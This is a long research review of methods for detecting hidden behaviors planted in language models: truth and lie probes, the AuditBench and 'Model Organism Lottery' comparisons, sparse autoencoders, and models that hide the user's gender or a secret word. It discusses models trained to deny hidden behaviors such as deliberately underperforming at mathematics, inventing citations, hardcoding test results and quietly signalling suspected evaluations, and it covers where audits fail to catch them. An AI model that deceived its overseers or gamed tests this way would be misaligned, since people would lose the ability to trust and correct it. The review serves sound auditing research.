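A truth probe needs a sentence to score, and a planted fact is already stated in one. A model trained on risky choices has only learned to pick gambles, and its training data doesn't include a sentence like "I prefer risk". The researcher can write that sentence and test whether the model represents it as true, or train a separate probe on activations at the moment of choice to measure how the model represents the choice itself.

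Suppose the researcher writes "I prefer risk" and "I prefer safety", presents each as the assistant's answer to a question, and scores both with a truth probe. The original model may already lean one way, so the quantity of interest is the change:

D = [T(risk) − T(safety)] in the trained model − [T(risk) − T(safety)] in the original model

A positive D would mean that training made the risk-seeking self-description look more like a true statement to the probe. Training might have the same effect on any favorable sentence about risk, so the researcher should also score sentences such as "Most people prefer risk". If their scores rise just as much, the probe has detected a general shift toward the concept rather than specific knowledge about the model. If only the first-person sentence's score rises, the result would show that the model can recognize a correct description of itself when the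 researcher supplies one. The model could still choose gambles without using that description.

A null result has several possible causes. The model may have the habit without representing it as its own. The probe, trained on statements about airlines and plants, might not work on sentences that begin with "I". Or the sentence may describe the habit inaccurately, as "I prefer risk" would if the model had learned to choose the larger prize. The researcher can test the probe on first-person statements with known answers, such as "I am a language model" and "I have a body", and can try several descriptions of the habit. If the result is still null after these checks, that would be some evidence that the model does not represent the habit in this form.

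The closest existing experiments use lie probes, which detect signs that a model is asserting something it represents as false. These experiments need models that deny what they have learned. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) built 13 such models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Each had one of seven hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations or deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and denied it when asked. The table compares three detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers correctly identified as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

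| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained lies | AUC: prompted lies | AUC: trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The AUCs fell less steeply than the accuracies because an AUC doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a reply a lie. Cooney and colleagues set that threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would count as lies. Both probes still ranked trained lies above honest answers more often than chance, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from a threshold that doesn't suit trained lies.

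A lie probe should also find nothing if the model has no contrary belief. Cooney and colleagues distinguish an internalized belief from a conditioned response, in which a model has learned to produce certain outputs without representing the reason for them. They surveyed seven earlier families of planted models and found limited evidence of internalized beliefs in most of them. They therefore trained their own models to reason in writing about the hidden behavior, and kept only the test responses whose reasoning showed the belief. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but the training transcripts state the planted belief outright. The results may therefore overstate what a probe could read from a model trained only on risky choices, which leave the belief unstated.

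A stronger probe recovered much more from similar models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts, roughly half containing a statement the model should know is false. Most of these falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript. Their largest probe reads several layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on seven of Cooney and colleagues' planted models and one new model.

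The researchers asked each model about a hidden goal it had and about goals it lacked, and hid its written reasoning from the probe. One model's lie could then read the same as another's honest denial, so the text alone couldn't distinguish them. The probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It scored 0.81 and 0.83 for two models with planted beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. That last score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior, which suggests that the model doesn't always represent the goal as its own.

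The model's own outputs were about as informative as the probe. After each denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median AUC was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe. Both AUCs may be higher than they would be in practice, because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could also recognize from the model's reasoning.

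The same design would suit the risk-seeking model. A researcher could make it say "I have no preference for risk" and compare the probe's score with the score for a model trained on safe choices, for which the denial is closer to the truth. But a high score would again require the model to represent its preference as a fact that the denial contradicts. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) also describes how a lie probe has nothing to detect in a model that sincerely believes its behavior is right.

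### Probing the moment of choice

The alternative is to record activations just before the model answers a question about gambles, with no sentence about its preferences in the prompt. As with Model B, a model that always gambles provides no contrasting examples to train the probe on. A model trained on safe choices would provide them, but the probe could then separate the two models by any trace of their different training runs. The original model is a better source because it takes some gambles and refuses others. The researcher can train the probe on those choices and then apply it to the risk-seeking model.

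Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, obtained a direction from a model's choices in a related way. They had Gemma 2 9B choose between two gambles, replaced the one it rejected with a random new gamble, and repeated this 3,000 times. The gambles Gemma kept most often were the ones it preferred. They then fitted a linear model to predict these preferences from the activations produced as Gemma judged how attractive each gamble was, and used the linear model's weights as a steering vector. This vector clearly changed Gemma's choices, but a vector made by contrasting words about risk with words about safety had little effect. A probe built from such words could therefore miss what drives the behavior.

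At a late layer, a choice probe is almost guaranteed to give a positive result, because the model computes its answer from those activations. The result would help locate the disposition but would be weak evidence of whether the model knows it has one. The probe might also be reading something simpler than risk. To check this, the researcher could offer the model two gambles with the same average and the same top prize. One pays $100 or nothing on a coin flip. The other pays $100 a quarter of the time, $50 half the time and otherwise nothing. A risk-seeking model should prefer the coin flip, whereas a model that has learned to choose the larger prize should have no preference. A model that follows a rule such as "maximize the chance of $100" would also prefer the coin flip, so the test would not rule out every simpler explanation.

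A null result can't mean that the disposition is absent, since the model's choices already show it. The researcher may have picked the wrong layer or token, or the information may not be linear. There is also a subtler possibility. In several experiments, training on risky choices amounted to adding nearly the same vector v to the activations on every input. The probe's score then becomes

w·(h + v) + b = (w·h + b) + w·v

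Every score in the trained model shifts by the same amount, w·v, so the ranking of its prompts and any AUC calculated within that model stay the same. Only a comparison of the trained model's average score with the original's can reveal the shift, which is zero if w and v are at right angles.

In ordinary chat models, Kocielnik and colleagues found that a direction derived from a model's choices has little to do with how the model describes itself. When they removed every component that their choice vectors shared with the vectors that change questionnaire answers, the remainder kept 92% of the effect on choices. Zhu and colleagues report broader effects, since their vectors also changed how risky the model rated real-life events, but they selected the most effective layer separately for each task. To connect a choice probe with self-knowledge in a planted model, a researcher would have to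 show that changing activations along the probe's direction alters both the model's choices and its account of them.

### Information that a probe can read and information that a model uses

Doubts about probes predate planted models. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked whether a successful probe has found structure in a network or has learned the task from its own training examples. They proposed control tasks, in which the same kind of probe predicts an arbitrary label assigned to each word. A probe that does well on arbitrary labels is good at memorizing, so its accuracy on real labels is weaker evidence about the network. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity. Yonatan Belinkov's later review of probing added a more basic objection, that a probe shows that activations correlate with a property, but the network may carry information it doesn't use to produce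 its output.

An activation in Llama 3.3 70B contains 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe can memorize almost any labeling of 200 statements, and its accuracy on those statements is worthless as evidence. Testing on a topic left out of training, as Slocum and colleagues do, is a good safeguard because facts memorized about 59 topics don't give the answer for the sixtieth.

Newer studies have added other controls. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for signs that a model recognizes a test, and compared its probes with simple rules based on prompt length and with random directions that had similar statistics. Kocielnik and colleagues counted a steering effect only if it exceeded the average effect of random directions by more than 3.5 standard deviations. They also built 12 "shortcut" directions for surface features such as large quantities and task wording.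 When they removed these from the vectors made from choices, 74% of the effect on choices remained, so most of it did not depend on those features.

Removing information from the model itself is a more direct test of whether the model uses it. When Kocielnik and colleagues deleted the 12 shortcut directions from the activations at every layer, steering no longer changed questionnaire answers, but it still did when they deleted 12 random directions instead. However, deleting the shortcut directions also changed the answers of unsteered models, so it may just have disrupted the model's ability to answer in the required format.

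Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, found the opposite gap, a direction that influences behavior but can't be used to read it. They trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 164,000 documents describing a family of models that print a section sign, §, whenever they believe someone is testing them. They then trained it on edited transcripts and preference pairs to print the sign without mentioning tests in its reasoning. The sign therefore provides a label for each prompt, which most planted models lack. It appeared in nearly all answers to two sets of standard exam questions, and in under 1% of answers when the system prompt said the conversation was not an evaluation.

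The researchers used ten probes from the original model to try to predict the sign before the planted model began its reasoning. The best had a median AUC of 0.66 over four sets of prompts and was close to chance on two of them. Another probe, built by contrasting prompts about evaluation with prompts about real use, had an AUC of 0.93 on a set of reasoning problems, but the first word of each prompt, always "Answer" or "Make", was enough to predict the sign with an AUC of 0.97.

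On real users' chats, the same contrast probe scored 0.48, yet its direction was the most effective one for steering. Adding the direction to the activations raised the share of those chats with a section sign from 15% to 38%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 1%. Both results are possible because a probe works only if the activations along its direction vary with the label from prompt to prompt. Steering requires only that the model's output change when a researcher pushes the activations in that direction, often further than they would normally go.

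The weak probe results could also reflect a mismatch between the sign and the probes. The planted model printed the sign mostly for prompts that looked like exam questions, and slightly less often for prompts where the original model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions. A probe for that suspicion could work properly and still fail to predict the sign. The probes also targeted whether the model notices a test, which varies from prompt to prompt. None targeted the rule that the documents had planted about what the model does when it notices one. That rule stays the same across prompts, so it gives a probe no contrast within the model.

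## Which kind of implant searches find: the direct comparisons

A probe tests for something the researcher has already thought of, so an auditor who doesn't know what a model has learned has to search more widely. The form of an implant may affect whether that search succeeds. Researchers can measure this by planting the same behavior in two copies of a model, by description in one and by demonstration in the other, and searching both in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues did so with AuditBench in February 2026 and found the copies trained on documents much easier to audit. Szablewski and colleagues published a similar comparison in July 2026 and revised it in October, with tighter control over how often each copy showed its behavior. They found neither form consistently easier to read.

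### Fourteen behaviors planted both ways

Sheshadri and colleagues audited versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play PRISM-4, a fictional assistant from a fictional company called Nexus Research. Some of the 14 behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others, such as inventing citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, appear only in particular settings. For each behavior, one copy was trained on 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, and another was trained on 3,000 demonstrations of the behavior mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats. Some demonstrations covered borderline situations so that the copy would learn the limits of the behavior.

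Many of the copies, especially those trained on documents, would describe the behavior when asked, so the researchers trained all of them further not to admit it. They applied a mild and a strong version of this hardening to both the SDF and the TD models, which produced four groups of 14 models each.

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model it is auditing and change that model's system prompt, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another language model checks whether any of them is right. This test is generous because the agent doesn't have to identify which guess is correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

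Across the tools, the agent succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on the mildly hardened SDF models, the easiest group, and 22.2% on the strongly hardened TD models, the hardest. These two groups differ in both form and hardening, so form alone can't explain the whole gap. The table compares the two forms with mild hardening only. Its last column averages five tools that read or change activations.

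| Mildly hardened models | Chat only | Chat and an activation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on documents (SDF) | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Trained on transcripts (TD) | 33.5% | 34.4% |

With chat alone, auditing success was 6.7 points higher on SDF models than on TD models. Activation tools widened the gap to 12.5 points, so about half of it was present without the tools. With strong hardening, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points on SDF models and 3.8 points on TD models, so they helped more on SDF models in only one of the two comparisons.

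An average over five tools also hides large differences between them. One tool added a steering vector meant to make the model more honest. The steered models often output admissions of faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating them. On the mildly hardened SDF models, this tool lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with chat alone, while the other four tools averaged about 51%. The best tools were activation oracles and a second steering vector that pushed the model toward disclosing hidden goals. Each beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviors. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

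### From a clue to a correct answer

Sparse autoencoders did help a great deal with one SDF model, which had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, because it rarely asked about legislation, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The tool listed features active while the model answered general questions about itself, including ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy until the bias became clear.

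The autoencoder revealed the topic, and the agent learned the rest by talking with the model. Other tools worked even better on the same model. Activation oracles led to 14 successful runs, and two tools that don't use the model's internals led to 15 each. Sheshadri and colleagues also used this model as one of 12 for tuning their tools, including the filter that selects which autoencoder features the agent sees, so the result here is probably better than an auditor could expect on a new model.

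In another case, the agent missed the meaning of a good clue. One behavior was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, a setting close to the right one. But the agent asked ordinary questions about puzzles and code and never tested for faked solutions.

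Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, an auditor should measure the sensitivity of the whole search, including the step where a person or agent reads the method's output. If a method lists the right feature for nine of ten positive controls, but the reader recognizes it in only three, the search has a sensitivity of 30%. The auditor should use that figure when deciding how much weight to give a failed search on a new model.

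### Tools that repeat the format of training

In AuditBench's most successful tool, a separate language model writes up to 100 openings of plain text, and the audited model continues them without any chat format. The tool doesn't use activations. With its results, the agent identified the behavior in 86.6% of runs on mildly hardened SDF models and 82.6% on strongly hardened ones. The agent averaged 58.0% over all four groups, which implies about 31% for TD models. With chat alone, it averaged 35.5% over all the models.

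This is by far the largest gap between the two forms, probably because the SDF models learned to continue plain text about PRISM-4. Given the opening of such a text, they can write something very like another training document, including a description of the behavior. TD models never trained on such documents, so they have nothing similar to reproduce. The tool's success is therefore good evidence of what the SDF models trained on, but weak evidence that they know it about themselves. The same tool would probably work well on Model A, which might continue an opening such as "A survey of the assistant's subscribers found" with a statement about women, but Model B has learned no such sentence.

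Another tool of this type, which had the models write the user's side of a chat, worked about equally well on the SDF and TD models for one behavior aimed at a particular group of users. The agent found that behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the SDF model and 14 on the TD model.

These results depended on the separate language model. In another condition, the agent could request plain-text continuations but had to write the openings itself. In two-thirds of the runs, it never requested any. It succeeded only about 15% of the time on the SDF behaviors that the automatic version reliably brought out. An auditor can therefore fail even with a method that works, because it uses the method too little.

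### What AuditBench leaves uncontrolled

Sheshadri and colleagues included 1,000 demonstrations of the behavior in the data for every model, including the SDF models, to keep the behavior from fading while they hardened the models. The comparison is therefore between models trained on descriptions plus some demonstrations and models trained on demonstrations alone. This probably makes the two kinds of implant look more alike than they are.

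The researchers also didn't match how often the models show their behavior. Every model shows it more often than the original Llama, but the rates differ between behaviors and between versions of the same behavior. If a TD model flatters its users less than the SDF version, the agent has less to notice in conversation, so its lower success rate on the TD model is weak evidence about the internals of either model.

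The first version of the strongly hardened models was also trained on faulty data. About 11% of the hardening examples ended with a user's message where an assistant's reply belonged, so some models wrote the user's next message themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments. The figures here come from the corrected models. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* includes AuditBench models in its tests for damage from training.

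### Matching how often the behavior appears

Szablewski and colleagues designed their study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, around unequal expression. They planted three quirks (false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and mentions of submarines in military contexts) in 61 models based on OLMo 2 1B and Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 1B, using seven training methods for each quirk.

Six of the methods add a separate stage of training to a finished chat model. They use documents, transcripts, or DPO preference pairs in which the favored reply shows the quirk. The researchers used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, which they call integrated training, repeats the chat model's normal preference training on up to about 385,000 pairs, with the quirk present in less than 2.5% of them. This is meant to resemble the way a real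 model might pick up an unwanted habit.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training to match expression rates, and measured the results on 435 prompts per quirk. For the OLMo models, nearly all versions were within 6 percentage points of the integrated one. Rates were around 30% for the baking facts, 12% for Italian food and 77% for submarines. As a baseline for the submarine rate, the original OLMo model already mentioned submarines in 21% of its answers to military prompts.

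The match is less close than it sounds when the rates are low. In the versions with mixed data, the SDF model favored Italian food in 14.0% of its answers and the TD model in 9.2%. The difference is only 4.8 points, but the SDF model showed the quirk about one and a half times as often. For baking, the TD models had the higher rates, at 29–31% compared with 23–24% for the SDF models.

Training on documents reached these rates with surprisingly few examples. On the baking facts, the OLMo model trained on either 960 documents or 3,584 transcripts, at the same learning rate. Documents are usually longer than single replies, so this doesn't show that they teach more per word. But it does show that a small model can act on a fact it has only read about, at least when the test questions are directly about the documents' subject.

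#### The submarine models that gave themselves away

Before using any activation tools, Szablewski and colleagues checked whether the quirks were visible in ordinary conversation. An investigator, again a language model, read replies to 20 unrelated prompts and guessed what was unusual about each model. It nearly always failed, as intended, except on the two OLMo models trained on documents about submarines. The researchers excluded these two and the matching Gemma models from the main results.

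The documents had spread the quirk beyond military topics. These two models mentioned submarines in 1.0% and 2.0% of replies to unrelated prompts, compared with 0.0% and 0.4% for TD models made with data from the same kind of generator. At 2%, an investigator who reads 120 replies should see submarines about twice, which may be enough to suggest the quirk.

Excluding these models is reasonable in a study of what activations reveal, because auditors can find a quirk visible in ordinary replies without an activation tool. But excluding them removes the clearest case in which the study's SDF models were easier to audit than its TD models. The main results compare documents and transcripts for only two quirks.

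### Which method is easiest to read depends on the quirk

Szablewski and colleagues used four reading methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. In the main tests, they applied each to the difference between the planted model's activations and those of an earlier version without the quirk. For oracles and steering, an investigator who didn't know the quirk had to identify it from the output. For the two lenses, a judge who knew the quirk marked which of the top 100 tokens were related to it.

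The table shows the average probability that the logit lens assigned to quirk-related tokens in OLMo. Each figure is the higher of the values from the last two layers. A dash marks the SDF models that the researchers left out.

| Training | Baking facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 2.4% | 0.02% | – |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | – |
| Transcripts only | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
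| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Preference pairs only | 0.07% | 0.11% | 20.8% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Integrated | 0.20% | 0.27% | 3.4% |

Documents leave the clearest trace for the baking quirk, preference pairs for Italian food, and transcripts for submarines. With the logit lens, the trace in the baking models is more than 50 times clearer for documents than for transcripts. On Italian food, documents and transcripts leave almost identical, nearly invisible traces, so testing only the baking models would give a misleading picture of how the two compare.

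Differences in how often the models showed the quirk can't explain the baking result, because the SDF models showed it slightly less often than the TD models. The content of the documents might explain it, since they are all about baking and the judge may have counted general baking words as related to the quirk. If so, the lens was again detecting the subject of the training text more than the false facts.

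Very small values mean little, because judges marked some tokens as relevant even when looking for a quirk the model didn't have. The researchers used these false matches to set a noise floor, and many logit lens results fell below it.

The large submarine figure also depends on the choice of layer. The same model scored 0.04% at the middle layer, which the Activation Difference Lens uses. Steering worked better at the middle layer for Italian food but at later layers for submarines, so no single layer is best for both.

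#### Other training choices that matter

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. It cut the submarine figure for transcripts from 68.7% to 16.2%, barely changed the baking figure for documents, and raised the Italian food figure for preference pairs from 0.11% to 1.9%. In the first version of the paper, mixing lowered the scores with activation oracles in four cases and raised them in two.

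This seems to conflict with the Activation Difference Lens results, where even a little ordinary text weakened the trace. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues retuned the training after mixing to keep the quirk about as frequent. In the earlier experiments, belief in the planted facts sometimes fell along with the trace, so mixing may have weakened the implant itself, not only the trace.

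The source of the examples mattered even when their form stayed the same. For the submarine quirk, the researchers trained one set of models on existing chat data, rewritten to include the quirk, and another on newly generated data. Both sets expressed the quirk at similar rates, but the models trained on generated data were harder to read with every training method and tool in the comparison. The order of the training data mattered much less. Two further runs of each baking model with reshuffled data gave similar scores, so the differences between methods are unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

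The ranking of training methods also changed with the base model. Szablewski and colleagues initially compared OLMo and Gemma on two quirks, using two reading methods for each. The training methods ranked similarly on both models in two of the four comparisons and quite differently in the other two. A result such as "transcripts are harder to read than documents" may therefore hold for one small model but not for another of the same size.

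Quirks planted through integrated training tend to be among the hardest to find. With activation oracles, the integrated models were among the hardest to read for every quirk. The logit lens results are less uniform, as the table shows, but the integrated model has the lowest figure for submarines. This matters when using planted models to learn about ordinary ones, because ordinary models acquire their habits during long and varied training, with no separate stage devoted to one habit.

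### Learning a quirk from another model's answers

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model trains on the replies of a teacher model that already has the quirk. This is a form of behavioral implanting even when the teacher learned the quirk from documents, because the student trains only on the teacher's answers.

The student always came from the other base model, because a student that shared its teacher's base model might have picked up the quirk through patterns unrelated to the content of the replies, as the cat-loving model did from numbers. The researchers again tuned the training so that each student showed the quirk about as often as its teacher.

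Quirks were much harder to detect in distilled models. With activation oracles, the investigator identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The researchers did not select the teacher's replies for the quirk, so it appeared in the student's training data only as often as the teacher showed it, which was roughly one reply in eight for the Italian food quirk. Such a student probably learned mostly the teacher's general way of answering, so the quirk would be a small part of how distillation changed the student.

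Not all students fit this pattern. Some had teachers that were never trained to have the quirk and showed it only because of instructions in the prompt. The students didn't see these instructions, yet their quirks were often fairly easy to read. But some of these students mentioned their quirks more often in unrelated replies, and some could be identified from ordinary conversation, so they aren't a fair comparison.

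Distillation is a realistic way to get Model B's training data. A researcher could tell a teacher model that its users are women, record its answers about iron and clothing, and train Model B on the answers alone. Whether Model B then resembles the easy or the hard distilled models may depend on how often the answers reveal the user's gender.

### What sparse autoencoders found

Sparse autoencoders produced so little signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results. They tested 12 Gemma models with an existing autoencoder of about 16,000 features and measured what fraction of the features strengthened by fine-tuning were related to the quirk. On general prompts, only one model, a submarine model trained on transcripts and other data, exceeded its noise floor, scoring 0.062 against 0.057. The highest-scoring Italian food model, trained on documents, reached 0.070,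 below its floor of 0.075.

When the prompts were about military topics but did not mention submarines, all five submarine models exceeded the noise floor. For Italian food, only one SDF model did, and on only one of two measures. So the autoencoder could help someone who already knew which topic to look at, but an auditor usually doesn't. The noise floors are imprecise because each is based on only seven control scores. The test also covers only one layer of one small model.

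This can also fit the AuditBench case, where the autoencoder found features for AI regulation without any prompt about regulation. The prompts identified the model as PRISM-4, and the training documents described how PRISM-4 treats regulation, so the prompts may have brought up the documents' subject in a way that a general question to a submarine model does not.

### Why the two studies disagree

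AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* measure different kinds of success. The AuditBench agent can use anything it notices in conversation, and an activation tool helps if it leads the agent to ask a better question. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues study what can be learned about a quirk from activations but not from ordinary replies, so they match expression rates and exclude models that are too easy to identify. They would therefore exclude an SDF model that mentions its quirk too freely, though AuditBench would count it as an auditing success.

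Differences in how often the models show their behavior could therefore account for some of the gap in AuditBench, including the 6.7 points that appeared with chat alone. It's hard to estimate how much. The researchers could match these rates and repeat the audit, or compare only pairs of models whose rates are already similar.

Each AuditBench SDF model also trained on 40,000 documents, more than 40 times as many as any SDF model in the other study. Sheshadri and colleagues used the whole set, while Szablewski and colleagues stopped training once the quirk reached the chosen rate. Training far past the point where a behavior appears could leave a much clearer trace of the text itself.

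The documents' subject may matter even more. The AuditBench documents name PRISM-4 and describe its behavior, and during the audit the system prompt identifies the model as PRISM-4. An SDF model has thus learned statements about PRISM-4 that are relevant when it is asked about itself. Szablewski and colleagues' documents convey quirks indirectly and don't describe the model. AuditBench is therefore the closer test of planted self-knowledge, but its SDF models may have learned facts about a character called PRISM-4 without connecting them to their own behavior.

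Access to the original model works in the opposite direction. Szablewski and colleagues could subtract the original model's activations, while the AuditBench tools had access only to the planted model. On the submarine model trained on transcripts alone, the logit lens assigned 68.7% of its probability to related tokens when applied to the difference, but 0.001% when applied to the planted model alone. This makes the logit lens's poor results in AuditBench much less surprising. They don't show that the TD models lack a readable trace, because nobody subtracted the original Llama's activations in those audits.

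Even with an original model available, the results depend on which model is subtracted and whether one is subtracted at all. Szablewski and colleagues normally subtracted an earlier model. When they instead subtracted a sibling model that had gone through ordinary preference training, the logit lens results changed widely. Skipping the subtraction also changed which training methods produced implants that looked easy to find. Activation oracles scored very differently across the Italian food models with the subtraction, but about the same on all of them without it.

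*The Model Organism Lottery* also has no test like the plain-text tool that worked well on AuditBench's SDF models. It applies its activation tools to ordinary chats on unrelated subjects, which gives document-trained models no advantage. If the researchers had prompted the OLMo models to continue plain text, the baking documents might have been as easy to recover as the descriptions of PRISM-4.

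The last major difference is size. Llama 3.3 has about 70 times as many parameters as OLMo 2 1B and may be much better at connecting a description with its own situation. In earlier experiments, larger models tended to act more on descriptions, and small models often failed to describe behavior they had learned. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because the studies also differ in other ways, including the fine-tuning method. Sheshadri and colleagues used LoRA, while Szablewski and colleagues updated all of the weights.

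Changing one factor at a time would show which of these explanations matters most. For example, researchers could rewrite the AuditBench documents to describe a rival company's assistant and train until the model showed the behavior as often as before. If the SDF models then became as hard to audit as the TD models, they had been easier to audit because the documents described them by name. If plain-text continuation still revealed the behavior, the format of the training data could explain most of the difference in auditing difficulty.

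## Planting knowledge about the user

The user-gender model that Cywiński and colleagues released in October 2025 is the real counterpart of Model B. It was built to contain a fact about the person using it, whereas AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* planted behaviors and facts about the world but none about the user. Tests on it show how well several methods can read knowledge about the user that a model has learned from behavior alone.

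### Training the gender model

Cywiński and colleagues trained two copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, one on answers suited to a woman and the other on answers suited to a man. Each copy learned from 500 first-person questions, with answers, on subjects such as health and lifestyle. In the published examples, both copies get the same questions, so each serves as a control for the other on the same topics.

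The data is less clean than Model B's in one respect. The female copy's answer about iron gives the figure "for most women" and discusses menstruation and pregnancy. It never states that the user is a woman, but training rewards the model for using many words about women, so a trace of "woman" in the activations could partly reflect this vocabulary. By contrast, the answers about dressing for an event mention neither gender and differ only in their assumptions about the person.

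The researchers added 150 examples in which the assistant refuses to say what the user's gender is. The trained model also often confused first-person and third-person pronouns, so they added 75 examples in which a user asks about the assistant's gender and the assistant replies that it is an AI and has none. The confusion suggests that the model had at first learned something vaguer than "the user is a woman". The 500 questions are all about the user, so nothing in them teaches the model to distinguish the user's gender from its own.

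To test whether the models use the fact, Cywiński and colleagues wrote 400 two-option questions that can't be answered without knowing the user's gender. One asks which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The original Gemma scored about as well as chance. The trained copies, without being told the gender, scored about as well as the original did when each question began by stating it. This is evidence that the copies use the fact rather than a collection of unrelated habits, although some of the test questions, including one about iron, are close to the training data.

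### What the reading methods found

The auditor in these tests was Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model. It received one question, the trained model's reply and usually the output of a reading method, then guessed whether the trained model took the user to be male or female. Its task was much easier than the AuditBench agent's because it was given the attribute to look for, gender.

The researchers used two sets of questions. Ordinary questions, such as how to sit at a desk or relieve eye strain, rarely need an answer that depends on the user's gender. Direct questions are meant to make the model reveal that gender, for example by asking it to settle a bet about whether the user is a man or a woman.

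All the methods read a middle layer at first-person pronouns in the question, such as "I" and "my", where the researchers expected the model to represent the user. The logit lens supplied its 200 top tokens. A simpler method, token similarity, compared the activations directly with the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. For the sparse autoencoder, the researchers ranked each feature f by

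score(f) = (average activation of f) · log(1/d_f)

where d_f is the share of ordinary text on which the feature is active. This pushes down features that are active almost everywhere. The auditor then saw either written descriptions of the top 200 features or the tokens closest to them.

The table shows how often the auditor guessed correctly, averaged over the female and male copies. The readings in the middle column come from the original Gemma.

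| Shown with the conversation | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions, original Gemma's activations | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.8% | 51.8% | 50.5% |
| Logit lens | 68.2% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| Token similarity | 55.7% | 49.3% | 57.9% |
| Feature descriptions | 85.4% | 50.0% | 87.0% |
| Tokens closest to features | 57.6% | 42.4% | 60.7% |

The auditor performed near chance when it had only the replies. Every method did better with the trained model's activations, though two did only slightly better. No method helped with the original model's activations, so the useful signal came from the fine-tuning and not from stereotypes in the questions.

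Cywiński and colleagues conclude that tokens are generally more useful to the auditor than feature descriptions, but the gender results show the reverse. One problem is that the tokens often pointed to both genders. For the male copy, one logit lens list has "masculinity" in sixth place and "Women" in 38th. Token similarity was worse for this copy, frequently ranking female words above male ones.

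The feature descriptions also had an advantage, because before guessing, the auditor went through the 200 features and kept only those explicitly related to gender. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested a similar method on the public gender models, and it fell to chance without this filter. The filter alone can't have produced the correct guesses, because the same procedure scored exactly 50% on the original Gemma. But the 85.4% measures how well the method works for an auditor who already suspects that the secret is the user's gender. An auditor searching for anything unusual would probably do much worse.

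The best method that used only the model's inputs and outputs did even better on direct questions, leading to the right gender in more than 95% of trials.

### When the answer doesn't require the fact

The same paper describes Taboo models, which play a guessing game. Each gives hints about one secret word, such as "gold", without saying it, and the word never appears in the training data. When a user asked for a hint, the logit lens raised the auditor's success rate from 42.1% to 84.0%. When a user demanded the word itself, the lens raised the rate only from 1.1% to 4.1%, and the other methods of reading the activations did no better.

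The model needs to use the idea of gold to give a good hint about it, but it can refuse just by recognizing what the user is asking for, and the same refusal works for any secret. Cywiński and colleagues give this as the reason for the low scores and say that the secret is represented internally in only a fraction of refusals. The model still has the knowledge in its weights, since it can give hints as well as before, but an auditor who read the activations only during refusals would find almost no trace of it.

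Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) had trained the first Taboo models a few months earlier, in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*. They found that, within a hint, the logit lens showed the secret word most clearly at tokens it could plausibly follow, such as "a" and "the". In a model whose word was "smile", the word's probability peaked at around layers 30 to 37. When they averaged one layer's probabilities over whole replies, the top-ranked word was correct 16.5% of the time. A separate model that read only the hints guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, so these models' activations were less informative than their hints.

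The gender model did not show the same collapse on direct questions. One likely reason is that the researchers took its readings at a different position. For the Taboo models, they used the tokens that open the assistant's reply. By then the model has processed the whole request, and its activations may already reflect a coming refusal. For the gender model, they used pronouns inside the question. A token's activations in these models depend only on the text up to that token, so at "my" in "what is my gender?", they can't reflect a refusal triggered by the word "gender". If training has led the model to represent the user as a woman at "my", that representation will be there whatever comes next. Reading both kinds of model at both positions would test this explanation.

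#### A correction to the first results

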